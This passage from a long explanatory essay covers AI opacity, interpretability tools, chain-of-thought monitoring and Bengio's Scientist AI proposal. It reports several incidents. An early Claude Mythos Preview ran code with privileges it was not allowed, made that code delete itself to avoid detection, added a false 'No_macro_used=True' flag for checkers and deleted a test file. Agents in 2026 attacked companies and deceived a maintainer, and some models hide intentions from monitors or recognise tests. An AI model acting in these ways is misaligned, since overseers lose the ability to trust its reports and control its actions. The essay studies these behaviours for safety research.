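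The difficulty of proof affects both sides of the debate. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model is secretly seeking power, and that the available methods would expose it only 5 per cent of the time. If those methods find nothing, the estimate should fall only to about 9.5 per cent. With a tool that exposed 90 per cent of such models, the same result would lower it to 1.1 per cent. If the tool never gave false alarms, a positive result would prove that the model was seeking power. While systems stay opaque, a lack of evidence should do little to reassure anyone, but it can't count as a sign of danger either. Amodei sympathised both with people who find the theoretical arguments thoroughly convincing and with those who find them laughable.

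Amodei also wrote in 2025 that nobody had solid evidence of deception or power-seeking in truly real-world scenarios. That statement is weaker after the incidents of 2026, in which agents under test attacked real companies and tried to deceive a real software maintainer. Investigators established what the agents had done from records of their actions and messages, without having to interpret the networks. They had more trouble establishing why, and Anthropic had to withdraw its first explanation. Opacity therefore hid the agents' behaviour less than Amodei's essay would suggest, though it did more to hide the cause.

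By January 2026, Amodei was describing the danger differently. In his later essay, he calls the combination of intelligence, agency, coherence and poor controllability "a recipe for existential danger". The first three are roughly capability and goal-directedness, and opacity matters only as one reason a system might be hard to control. He considers the objection that an AI would no more go on a killing spree than a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, would, because neither has a source for such an impulse. He replies that AI models have already shown obsessions, deception and blackmail that their developers didn't want. But he also rejects the claim that training will inevitably produce power-seeking, which he regards as a vague argument mistaken for proof.

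He still considers interpretability important as a way of finding faults. A watch can tick normally and still be about to break, and someone who opens it may see the worn part. Similarly, people who could read a model might work out what it would do in a situation they can't safely stage, such as a real chance to take power.

### Two meanings of "black box"

Belrose and Pope, who criticised the counting argument for scheming, deny that neural networks are black boxes. Nora Belrose first made this case in writing in September 2023, in *AI pause will likely backfire*. She argued that brains are the real black boxes, because a human brain has 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, and scientists can measure only a tiny fraction of them. She called a neural network a "white box" because its developers can read and change every number in it.

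Gradient descent uses this access to calculate how to adjust every weight, so Belrose thinks a network could almost never trick it. She also thinks training would almost surely weaken a secret plan to kill people, because the plan would not improve the network's score. She and Quintin Pope repeated the argument later that year in the essay "AI is easy to control", which put the risk of extinction from AI at about 1 per cent.

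Nate Soares of MIRI objected in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* that there is "a huge gap" between having the weights and understanding what is going on inside. Pope answered in the comments that Soares had completely missed the point. He said the white-box claim was about how well a training method can control a system, even if the person using the method has no idea how the system works, and had almost nothing to do with interpretability.

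In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, tried to separate how well people understand a model from how much access they have to its insides. A satisfying explanation of why a language model answered "apple" rather than "banana" might take decades of work, whereas the designers of an aeroplane could probably explain its odd behaviour fairly quickly. But developers can look at every weight in the model and run gradient descent on all of them, which nobody can do even to a mouse's brain. Byrnes hoped that everyone could accept both facts. He thought neither was enough by itself to make someone optimistic or pessimistic, and he asked people to stop using the words "black box" and "white box".

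The words are especially confusing because both apply to the same procedure. Critics of current AI call gradient descent a black-box method because nobody designs the mechanism it produces, while Belrose and Pope call it a white-box method because it works directly on the weights. In the network with one weight, which starts at 1 and should end at 3, gradient descent calculates the slope of the squared error, −16, from the numbers inside the network. Someone who could only change the weight and see the resulting error would have to try a weight such as 1.1, see the squared error fall from 16 to 14.44, and estimate the slope as −15.6. With a billion weights, they would need a billion trials to estimate the slopes that gradient descent calculates by running the calculation once forwards and once backwards.

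Access to the weights therefore makes training very effective at improving whatever it measures, but it doesn't reveal faults that the score doesn't measure. Suppose the small network also has a second input, z, with its own weight, v, so that its output is wx + vz. The slope of the squared error with respect to v is 2 × (output − right answer) × z. If z is 0 in every training example, this slope is always 0. Training brings w to 3 but leaves v at its starting value, say 50, even though the training program can read v. When z is later 1 and x is 2, the network outputs 56 instead of 6.

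Belrose would reply that training favours simple solutions. Many training programs do shrink every weight a little at each step, which would gradually remove v. But this wouldn't remove a wrong goal that helps a network score well. In CoinRun, the training program had full access to the network and still strengthened the habit of going right, because going right earned points. Training would likewise preserve a schemer's hidden goal, because that goal would be the schemer's motive for scoring well.

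The two meanings of "black box" matter for different kinds of fault. Being able to change every number in a system lets people repeat experiments as often as they like and helps them correct faults that show up in its behaviour, while understanding the system would help with faults that haven't shown up yet. If AI systems improve gradually and fail visibly while they are still weak, access may be enough. Belrose expects this kind of progress, and she attributes almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment to sudden jumps in capability, which would leave no time for correction. Soares expects people's first theory of how these systems think to fail, as first theories usually do, when a system first has a real opportunity to overpower people. They disagree about timing and hidden goals, which no definition of "black box" will resolve.

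Belrose also points out that parents can't read or edit a child's neurons, yet most children grow up to be reasonably decent, which counts against treating opacity as sufficient for danger. Byrnes attributes this mostly to evolution, which gave children drives to fit in and care about others. A network has no such drives unless training happens to produce them. But if Byrnes is right, people can trust an opaque mind when they have good reason to think its motives are sound.

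Soares replies that researchers who learn how networks work will probably see ways to make them more efficient, and he expects this to happen before they learn enough to align the networks. Interpretability would then make networks less opaque but more capable, which might leave the world in more danger. He still calls access to the weights a reason for hope. Another reason Byrnes is pessimistic is that somebody might build a dangerous system even if a safe method were available and easy to use.

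People might also learn to control advanced AI before they fully understand it. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) asks how they should act if they can reliably control and verify a system at that point. If they could, most of the extinction argument would fail even though the system was still opaque.

### How the argument fared with the public

*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes how AI Impacts tested its arguments on about 570 Americans in four polls, 500 of them in the main one. Each person estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause humanity to "go extinct or be substantially disempowered", read one argument, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the probability again. The researchers added an eleventh argument as a control, which presented AI's likely contribution to music production as a threat to humanity.

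In the main poll, 20 per cent of respondents raised their estimates, 15 per cent lowered them and 65 per cent didn't change them. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 per cent, from 24 per cent. The black-box argument was among the weakest at raising estimates, along with the control and two others that the researchers had also expected to do badly. But AI Impacts calls the poll "small and scrappy". With eleven arguments and 500 people, only about 45 people would have read each argument, so a few answers could change the ranking.

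Even a much larger poll would be weak evidence of whether the argument is sound. People rated the music argument the third most compelling of the eleven, perhaps because AI probably will change music production, but that is no reason to expect extinction. Estimates also varied with the design of the poll, which has nothing to do with AI. In the first poll, which printed counterarguments under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates and 7 raised them. People also gave lower estimates when they chose from buttons than when they typed a number or used a slider.

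It is also unclear how seriously people mean such numbers. In a survey of 3,008 registered US voters, 27 per cent called extinction from AI likely, but only 6 per cent put AI among their two most important issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

The argument from expert opinion did worst at raising estimates. A reader of the AI Impacts post suggested that this was because the text gave 5 per cent as an example of the experts' estimates, and many people had started higher. Anyone who found the experts convincing therefore had reason to lower their own estimate.

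## Experiments in reading what a model is thinking

If opacity adds to the danger by hiding faults, tools that make models more readable should reduce that danger. Researchers can read a language model's activations, which are the numbers its neurons pass on while it processes a text, or its chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes out. The activations carry everything the model computes, but researchers have to translate them. The chain of thought is easier to read because it is usually in plain English, but the model can leave things out of it.

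### From numbers to words

At each layer, a language model represents each piece of text as a list of thousands of numbers, called an activation. The simplest tool for interpreting an activation is a probe, a short calculation used to detect one concept. To build a probe for whether a model recognises a test, researchers write pairs of similar prompts, only one of which mentions a test, and compare the activations. Suppose each activation has just two numbers, which average (3, 1) when the prompt mentions a test and (1, 1) when it doesn't. The difference is (2, 0). For a new activation of (2.8, 5), the probe computes 2 × 2.8 + 0 × 5 = 5.6. The midpoint of the two averages scores 4, so the probe counts the new activation's higher score as a sign of a test.

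A probe finds only what somebody thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns its own dictionary of concepts, called features, and rebuilds each activation from as few of them as possible. Training makes this quantity small:

‖h − (f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …)‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

Here h is the activation, each d is a feature's direction, each f is how strongly that feature is present, and λ sets the penalty for using features. Suppose the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (3, 4). The first two features can rebuild it with strengths of 3 and 4, for a total of 7. The third can rebuild it alone with a strength of 5, so training favours using the third. This is how the method can find more concepts than there are neurons. A person or another model then names each feature after looking at the texts that activate it most. These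 names can be wrong, and the method can't detect a concept that is missing from the dictionary.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer kind of tool that produces sentences. It consists of two copies of a model, trained together at Anthropic. One copy, the verbalizer, turns an activation into a few paragraphs of text, and the other has to rebuild the activation from that text alone. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the text must have preserved much of the information. The tools scored 0.6 to 0.8 on a scale where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 is a perfect copy.

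The text can score well without being true or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues kept it readable by first training both copies on ordinary summaries. Without this step, some early runs produced garbled text while the score went up. The finished verbalizers still produce made-up claims. Given a passage about Korean historical records, one named a particular chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims were more often right when they concerned the general theme rather than details, and when they recurred across neighbouring words rather than appearing once. But researchers could check only claims about the text in front of the model, because nobody can look up whether a claim about the model's beliefs is true.

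Researchers can check such claims indirectly by editing the verbalizer's text and seeing whether the model's behavior changes to match. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the verbalizer's text at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers replaced the rabbit with a mouse, turned both versions of the text back into activations, and shifted the model's activations in the direction of the difference between them. The model then ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" only about half the time, but this suggests that the verbalizer had found part of a real plan.

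Reading the activations led researchers to the cause of a fault in early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The verbalizer's texts mentioned Russian well before anything in the prompt plausibly suggested it, as if the model were treating Russian as the user's real language. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a translated question with an untranslated answer, and they found such examples when they searched the training data.

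### An audit with a known answer

These tools are hard to grade on an ordinary model because nobody knows what the right reading would be. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues made a model with a hidden objective that they knew. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later used it to test their own tool, describe it as a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 that learned its objective in two stages. In the first stage, it was trained on invented documents about a University of Oxford study that had supposedly found 52 biases in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. According to the documents, reward models give higher scores to recipes that include chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. In the second stage, the model learned to act on 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so.

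An auditor who notices chocolate in an omelette recipe has found only a symptom. To succeed, the auditor must discover that the model has learned about the biases and exploits them. In earlier audits, AI agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the invented documents but failed with one trained without them, so the tool may have worked mainly as a complicated way to search those documents.

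Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the job to agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and some of these agents found the hidden objective without any training data. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate in it, and applied the verbalizer to the answer. The verbalizer described the behaviour as an instance of "known reward model biases". Sparse autoencoders trained on general text did not reliably help. They had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea connecting the chocolate to the medical advice.

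A verbalizer trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but missed the objective behind them. The tool also didn't help agents find more of the model's odd habits. Agents that could search only the first-stage documents did well without it, because they often searched for "reward model" and found the invented study almost immediately. Agents with all the training data did worse, because they expected the fault to come from the second stage and mostly searched there.

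This is good evidence that people can sometimes read a concealed objective from a network, but weaker evidence that they could read a goal nobody planted. The model had read a description of its objective in English, and the verbalizer started as a copy of the model, so both had learned how to describe it. No document would describe a goal that emerged unplanned, as one did in the coin game. The model had also learned to hide its objective from users, which is easier than hiding it from someone inspecting its activations.

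### What the tools found in Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic used all three tools on Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released to selected organisations in April 2026. It described the results in the model's system card, the safety report published with it. Most of the results concern earlier versions of the model, and Anthropic did not see the worst behaviour in the final version.

In one session, an early version lacked permission to edit some files. It found a way to run code with privileges it wasn't supposed to have, and it designed that code to delete itself afterwards. The model wrote that the deletion would keep later file comparisons clean, a plausible reason that someone reading only its comment might have accepted. But features for concealment and strategic manipulation were active at the time, and the verbalizer's output described the step as a "cleanup to avoid detection".

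In another session, the model had to work without macros, which are small automated scripts. It used one anyway and added the line `No_macro_used=True`, which was false and had no other function. The model wrote nothing about being graded, but the verbalizer described the line as a signal to "potential checkers". When the model deleted a test file in another task, the verbalizer mentioned grading at about 10 per cent of the tokens (words or pieces of words). The sparse autoencoder showed no sign of grading, and Anthropic suspects that the autoencoder's dictionary was too small to include the concept.

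Anthropic also looked for signs that the model recognised safety tests. It found them in 7.6 per cent of the model's turns in automated tests, and in most of those turns the model had not mentioned the test. In ordinary coding work inside the company, it found them in only seven of about 2,700 turns. Researchers then weakened the activations associated with being tested and reran some of the tests. The model misbehaved moderately more, mostly by going along with people who wanted to misuse it. Its tendency to deceive people or seek power changed little. This partly answers the worry that a model behaves well only when it spots a test. However, the result depends on how well the researchers identified the activations that represent a test, and their probe for this was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbalizer.

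Researchers found it easier to identify a feature than to work out what it did. A feature for "unsafe and risky code" was active while the model was searching for login credentials it had no right to use. When researchers strengthened the feature, the model often stopped and refused to continue, the opposite of what an engineer might expect. When they weakened it, the model did the task by ordinary means without searching for credentials. In some other situations, a moderate increase made misbehaviour more likely and a larger one made it less likely. The feature seems to represent both the idea of doing something risky and a warning against it, which supports MIRI's view that developers won't find a "badness" circuit they can simply cut out.

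Strengthening activations associated with peace and relaxation led the model to deliberate less and take more destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission. Strengthening those associated with frustration and paranoia had the opposite effect. Researchers learned this by intervening on the activations and counting what the model did, and they probably wouldn't have guessed it from the features' names.

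### Can these tools become reliable enough?

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argued in 2025 that interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI. The tools lose information and make errors, and researchers have no complete list of a model's thoughts to show them what the tools missed. So researchers may find evidence of deception, but they can't show that a model is free of it. Nanda expects this to get harder as models become more capable. Amodei had hoped for tools that would reliably reveal most faults, but Nanda thinks no known method, including interpretability, is likely to give that much assurance about a superintelligence.

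His own reply is that an unreliable method can still be useful. Suppose one check misses 10 per cent of deceptive models and another misses 20 per cent. If their failures are unrelated, only 2 per cent of deceptive models pass both. But if every model that passes the first check also passes the second, 10 per cent pass both. Reading activations is valuable as an extra check because it fails for different reasons than watching behaviour does. A model that recognises a test can behave well in it, but may not be able to control its activations. A much more capable system might be able to do both, and the second check would then add nothing in the case that matters for extinction.

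Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott raised a different objection in 2025, doubting that people could ever explain a large network in terms of its parts. A network that needs billions of numbers to work may have no explanation short enough for a person to grasp, just as nobody explains the weather by following each molecule of air. They pointed out that DeepMind researchers had spent months studying how one large model picks a letter in multiple-choice questions, and that their explanation held only partly when the question format changed. Hendrycks and Hiscott preferred to work from the top down, studying patterns across a whole network that correspond to something like honesty.

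Much of this objection doesn't apply to the newer tools. Anthropic calls its verbalizer "non-mechanistic" because it describes what an activation contains without explaining how the network produced it. The mood experiments also worked from the top down. Such methods may be able to catch a dangerous plan without showing how the network formed it.

But the objection applies when developers want to repair something. Anthropic tried to work out how the later stages of training had made some kinds of misbehaviour more common in Mythos Preview, but found it hard to trace the change to particular features, partly because a feature's effects changed during training. In some cases, simple text searches of the training data worked better. Together with the Russian answers, this suggests that developers will often fix a model by correcting its training data, using the tools to work out what to search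 for.

### Agents that plan in plain language

Developers could avoid much of this work if AI systems did their important thinking in words. In 2023 the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argued that "language agents" significantly lower the risk of an existential catastrophe. A language agent is a program that repeatedly calls a language model and keeps its goals, memories and plans in text files. One of their examples came from a simulated town that Stanford researchers had built. The researchers wrote in one character's description that she wanted to throw a Valentine's Day party. The program stored her plans as sentences, and she invited other characters, who passed the news on.

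Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini thought this design eased three problems. Developers write the goal in ordinary language, so they don't have to express it as a score. The agent doesn't have to infer the goal from training examples, which is where the agents in the coin game went wrong. And people can read the agent's beliefs and plans, then predict its behavior from its goals and beliefs, much as they predict one another's.

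This would make an agent far more readable than the network inside it, but the network still interprets the goal and chooses each step. If training has given it a habit of cheating, a written instruction to be honest may not be enough. The agents that attacked real companies in 2026 also had written instructions. The argument is strongest if language models remain rather passive predictors that take their goals from the text they are given, and it weakens as reinforcement learning gives them persistent habits of their own.

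By 2025 the leading models routinely wrote long chains of thought. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, AISI and other organisations, called this a "unique opportunity" for safety, because a person or another AI can read the text and look for an intention to misbehave. The paper also warned that some misbehaviour would go undetected and that the opportunity might be fragile. Later that year, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* said that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring its actions and outputs alone.

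Some reassuring evidence suggested that models couldn't easily disguise their written reasoning. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, published in March 2026, tested 13 models on more than 13,000 tasks with an added instruction about the reasoning, such as to avoid certain words or use only lowercase letters. No leading model complied more than 15.4 per cent of the time, and one complied only 0.1 per cent of the time. Models often wrote that they were breaking the instruction and kept breaking it. Larger models did somewhat better, while longer reasoning made control harder. But following a rule about lowercase letters is only a rough stand-in for hiding a plan. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) calls it an open question whether models that control their reasoning better are harder to monitor.

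Writing out a chain of thought may also make a model behave more safely. In tests of Mythos Preview, Anthropic found that the model was less likely to take a destructive action if it deliberated in writing first, apparently because the deliberation brought up the risks. If this holds more widely, a model that stopped reasoning in writing might become more dangerous even if nobody had been reading its reasoning.

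### When a model no longer needs to write

A model writes out its reasoning partly because it can do only so many steps of a calculation in one pass. Text goes through a fixed number of layers before the model produces the next word, and writing down an intermediate result lets the model continue the calculation in the next pass. For example, a network that can do 4 steps in one pass has to write down at least two intermediate results to solve a problem that takes 12, and anyone can read them. A network that can do all 12 steps in one pass can write the answer without any intermediate results.

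Recent models can do much more without writing out their working. In AISI's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had managed problems of at most about 6 minutes, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes this as one of several changes that make models harder to oversee. In the report behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write that some of the changes came faster than they had expected.

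The jump from 6 minutes to 40 seems to put Astra ahead of the earlier trend. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the safety research group Redwood Research estimated how long a task models could do without written reasoning, measured by the time people need for it. That length had doubled roughly once a year, and going from 6 minutes to 40 takes nearly three doublings. The comparison is loose because AISI and Redwood used different problems.

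OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) connects the change to how well a model predicts text before any further training. The usual measure of this is perplexity, the number of equally likely words the model is in effect choosing between. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, which falls to 2 if the probability rises to 1/2. The researchers found that models with lower perplexity could reason better without writing. Some changes in the design of the network had the same effect, and reinforcement learning could increase a model's control over what it wrote. The researchers call these measures imperfect, but expect models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*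 (draganover, 2026), a blogger gathered evidence from other sources for the same link with perplexity.

Developers can make a model less readable without intending to. A main aim of pre-training is to lower perplexity, which means predicting text better. Better prediction makes the model more capable, and it then needs to write out less of its reasoning, so opacity is in this case an effect of capability. Greater capability could also make the model more dangerous, so a correlation between opacity and danger would not show that one causes the other.

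The online essay *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's system card, which reports that Astra's chain of thought reveals less about its misbehaviour than those of earlier models. Astra also attempted more unauthorised attacks in AISI's simulations, but this doesn't show that writing less made it behave worse, because its training could have caused both. To test whether writing less has that effect, researchers would have to compare models that differed only in how much they wrote.

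More capable models aren't always harder to read. Redwood's researchers attribute most of the progress since GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, to reasoning that models write out. With written reasoning, the length of software task that agents could complete doubled about every six months, twice as fast as Redwood's figure without it. So for some years, models became more capable largely by producing more text that people could read. Developers can also train models to be more readable. In *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), researchers used further training to restore much of what monitors had lost when models' reasoning became less informative. The same method also made models that hadn't deteriorated easier to monitor.

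It is uncertain whether companies will do this and accept any loss in performance. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, helped write the 2025 paper on the fragile opportunity. During the debate about Astra, he warned against a race into unmonitorability, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*. Earlier that year, AISI had interviewed 25 experts for the study behind *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*. The experts disagreed about whether designs that reason entirely in activations would replace written reasoning. The study found that oversight largely worked for current systems but depended on properties likely to erode, and that newer methods were not mature enough to make up for the loss. Verbalizers, one of these newer methods, could in principle still work on a model that writes nothing.

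### From finding a fault to removing it

A tool that finds a bad goal lowers the risk only if somebody then does something that works. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a new system has a wrong goal. A tool would detect this 90 per cent of the time, there is a 50 per cent chance that developers would act on the warning, and there is a 50 per cent chance that their fix would succeed. The chance that the system goes into use with a wrong goal is then

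0.20 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.155, or 15.5 per cent.

The numbers are invented, and a system with a wrong goal wouldn't necessarily kill anyone. But the calculation shows how much depends on the steps after detection.

| Fault detected | Developers act | Fix works | Remaining chance of a wrong goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | – | – | 20% |
| 90% | 50% | 50% | 15.5% |
| 100% | 50% | 50% | 15% |
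| 90% | 100% | 50% | 11% |
| 90% | 50% | 100% | 11% |
| 50% | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| 90% | 100% | 100% | 2% |

If nothing else changes, making the tool perfect lowers the risk by only half a percentage point. Making sure that developers always act lowers it by 4.5 points, as does making sure that their fixes always work. A tool that misses half of all faults would lower the risk more if developers always acted and their fixes always worked than a perfect tool would if they acted half the time and their fixes worked half the time.

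The chance that a fix works depends on what developers try. The most tempting method is to train the model until the warning disappears, but MIRI cautions that this may only hide the fault. Anthropic says it never used feature activations as a direct training signal for Mythos Preview, and OpenAI has committed to not training directly on its leading models' chains of thought. Developers could also refuse to release the system, which is certain to work as long as the system stays contained and nobody else builds one like it. But this costs more than a repair, so they may be less willing.

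In the same calculation, the risk would rise most for the developers who are best at fixing the problems they detect if models became harder to read. If detection fell from 90 to 50 per cent, the risk would rise from 2 to 10 per cent for developers who always act and always succeed, but only from 15.5 to 17.5 per cent for those who act half the time and whose fixes work half the time.

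## Two designs that each remove one suspected cause

Developers could rely less on finding and fixing faults if they built AI differently from the start. One research programme would build a very capable network with no goals, even if much of it stays unreadable. Another would accept an unreadable network, whatever its goals, but let it act only when a proof shows that the action is safe. Nobody has built either design at the scale of a leading model, but each would test a different explanation of where the danger comes from.

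### A predictor without goals

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, proposed Scientist AI, a system that would explain the world without trying to change it. Yoshua Bengio is a pioneer of neural networks and now also directs research at LawZero, a nonprofit that is developing the design. It is meant to prevent faults like those of 2026, when agents coordinated "toward goals nobody had specified", as Bengio wrote in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*

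Bengio and his co-authors argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, ways to act on the world, and goals, and that removing any one of these would prevent most kinds of loss of control. Their design keeps the intelligence, removes the goals, and limits the system's actions to stating probabilities. They define a goal as a preference for one outcome over another, all else being equal. A program that learns from evidence to tell cats from dogs has no goal in this sense, but it would have a slight preference if its programmers made it give cats twice as much weight as dogs.

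Scientist AI has two parts. The world model proposes theories that explain the data, written as statements about causes and effects. The inference machine is a neural network that answers questions by averaging over those theories. Theories that fit the data better get more weight, and, as in AIXI, each extra bit needed to write a theory down halves its weight. Unlike AIXI, the system would not choose actions.

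Suppose two theories explain everything known about a new pesticide equally well, but the second takes three more bits to write down, so the first gets a weight of 8/9 and the second 1/9. If the first gives a 1 per cent chance that the pesticide will poison a town's wells, and the second gives 90 per cent, the combined estimate should be 8/9 × 0.01 + 1/9 × 0.9, or about 11 per cent. Ordinary training could produce a network that relies entirely on the first theory and outputs 1 per cent.

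Scientist AI would also treat its training text differently than a language model does. If a company wrote that its pesticide was harmless, the system would record that the company wrote this and separately estimate whether it was true. One possible explanation for the sentence is that the company wants to sell the pesticide. Bengio and his co-authors hope that a system trained to explain what people write, instead of imitating it, won't pick up their goals.

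The theories should be readable, because short statements about causes usually are. But Bengio and colleagues expect the inference machine's quick answers to remain mostly uninterpretable. They compare the machine to a physicist who knows the equations for flowing water but judges by intuition how it will move, and may not be able to explain that judgment. Similarly, the rules of Go fit on a page, but playing it well takes a large network. Users could ask the system to justify any step in more detail, but they couldn't read the whole calculation.

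### Blocking risky actions

Scientist AI could be used as a guardrail that checks what another AI system proposes to do. Suppose an agent that runs a chemical company proposes to sell the pesticide, and its instructions forbid serious harm to the public. Scientist AI would work out the plausible meanings of "serious harm" and estimate the probability that the sale would violate the instructions under at least one of them. The guardrail would block the sale if this probability was above a limit that people had set. With a limit of 5 per cent, it would block the pesticide, while a guardrail that relied on the first theory alone would approve it.

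The guardrail has to be at least as capable as the agent it checks, or the agent may find harmful actions that the guardrail doesn't detect. The guardrail would therefore have to keep up with the leading agents. In the short term, Bengio and his co-authors would adapt an existing language model to serve as the guardrail, though they admit it would not be perfectly reliable.

A later version of the design compares the risk of releasing an answer with the risk of withholding it. This works where doing nothing is the safe choice. For an agent running a power grid in a storm, doing nothing might cause a disaster, so the designers would have to specify a safe fallback.

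### Could training bring the goals back?

Even a system that only makes predictions can affect what happens. Suppose people will withdraw their savings if a trusted predictor gives their bank a 90 per cent chance of failing, but will leave them there if it gives a 5 per cent chance. Either prediction would turn out roughly right, so accuracy doesn't determine which one the system should give. If developers rewarded the system for accuracy over the long run, it could score better by making the world more predictable. Under the 2025 paper's proposal, the system instead predicts what would happen if nobody saw the prediction. That question has a single right answer, but the bank's customers care about what will happen when people do see the prediction.

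Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, rely more on how developers train the system. They require "consequence-invariant" training, which never favours one version of the predictor over another because of what happens when people use its answers. The system learns from a fixed set of data. It can learn to predict an answer's consequences, but it gets no reward for causing them. A chatbot that learns from users' ratings, by contrast, scores higher when its answers please people.

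They then argue that such training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor by accident. They sort the possible predictors into groups with about the same training score. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. Then

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

To show why R should be tiny, they imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Seriously harming 100 users might require the guardrail to wrongly approve 100 messages to each of them, or 10,000 errors in all. If one predictor in 100 made any given error, and the errors were independent, only one in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make all 10,000.

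The theorem doesn't assume independence, and the illustration is much weaker without it. A single habit can cause thousands of errors, as when the agent in the coin game kept running to the right. Suppose one predictor in a million habitually underrates the harm in friendly-sounding messages, and this is enough to make it dangerous. R is then at least one in a million. If training could make such predictors 10,000 times more common, the bound would rise to 1 per cent. Bengio and his co-authors require training to include questions about harm, so this habit would lower a predictor's score, and they see no reason for training to favour it. But they also say neither C nor R can be computed directly in practice.

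LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls the argument a formal case that rests on assumptions, "not an absolute guarantee". The argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes, or agents that people build around the predictor. It also depends on the assumption that many answers, each acceptable by itself, won't together cause a disaster.

Opacity becomes a problem again when developers try to confirm that the goals are gone. Bengio, in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, argued that the system may withhold knowledge but won't lie. The 2026 paper concedes that the network might hold beliefs it can't put into words. In the worst case, a hidden planner could give coherent explanations almost everywhere and distort only the few answers that matter for safety. The paper argues that such planners should be extremely rare, but this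 claim again depends on C and R.

Developers could test part of this by training many predictors from different random starting points, grouping those with similar scores, and searching each group for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, though finding none wouldn't prove it. Developers could also use pairs of questions to test whether a predictor distinguishes "this is true" from "someone said this". Bengio and colleagues leave these experiments to future work.

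Researchers at LawZero disturbed the activations of existing language models while the models processed one sentence, then asked them which sentence it was. Models from three families could easily identify it, often with perfect accuracy. Developers sometimes use a similar disturbance during training, so a network might be able to recognise training without any clue in the text. That would remove one obstacle to a predictor that is honest in training and dishonest afterwards, though the experiments didn't find such a predictor.

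### Planning, wrappers and competitors

Accurate prediction may require planning. To predict a chess champion's next move, a system has to work out which moves are good, and a system that could predict any planner would need to be able to plan. Bengio and his co-authors answer that modelling an agent is different from being one. A detective can work out what a burglar will do next without wanting to steal anything. But this example doesn't show that a network will always use planning only to model other agents.

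One participant in an online discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* thought the differences between Scientist AI and reinforcement learning no longer hold at high levels of capability, and saw no real assurance of safety. Another replied that developers are more likely to create a dangerous agent the more their training rewards outcomes. The reply seems right, but it supports only the modest claim that Scientist AI would be safer than reinforcement learning.

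The blog post *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* raises another problem, which is that a predictor with no goal of its own could still lead people to build an agent. If somebody asks it how to cure cancer, an honest answer might include building an agent to do the research, and people could follow that advice. The post also argues that the best way to do science is to go looking for information, as an agent would.

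The 2025 paper's proposal is to choose experiments by how much they should reduce uncertainty. If two theories are equally likely, an experiment that would turn out the same under both provides no information, and one that is certain to rule out one of them provides one bit. People would then decide whether to run the suggested experiment. Seeking information is also a goal, but people have written it down and can read it. The most informative experiment might be dangerous, so the guardrail would have to check it first.

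Anyone with access to the predictor could also turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent should do next to reach some goal, carrying out the answer, and reporting what happened. Bengio and his co-authors list this among the risks. When a system needs to act, they would put its goals in ordinary code around the predictor, where people can inspect them. The result would resemble the readable machine with a known goal, and the goal could still leave out something important. Unlike that machine, though, this system would have a predictor, which could reveal the omission before the system acted.

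According to the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio in 2026, the biggest practical objection to Scientist AI until recently was that people want agents and it isn't one. Bengio now believes he can turn the predictor into a capable agent and keep its safety guarantees. Critics reply that leading AI is advancing so fast, and costs so much to match, that Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter. It could still act as a guardrail for other companies' agents, but only if those companies chose to use it or governments required them to. Bengio and his co-authors say laws and international treaties are needed as well as technical solutions.

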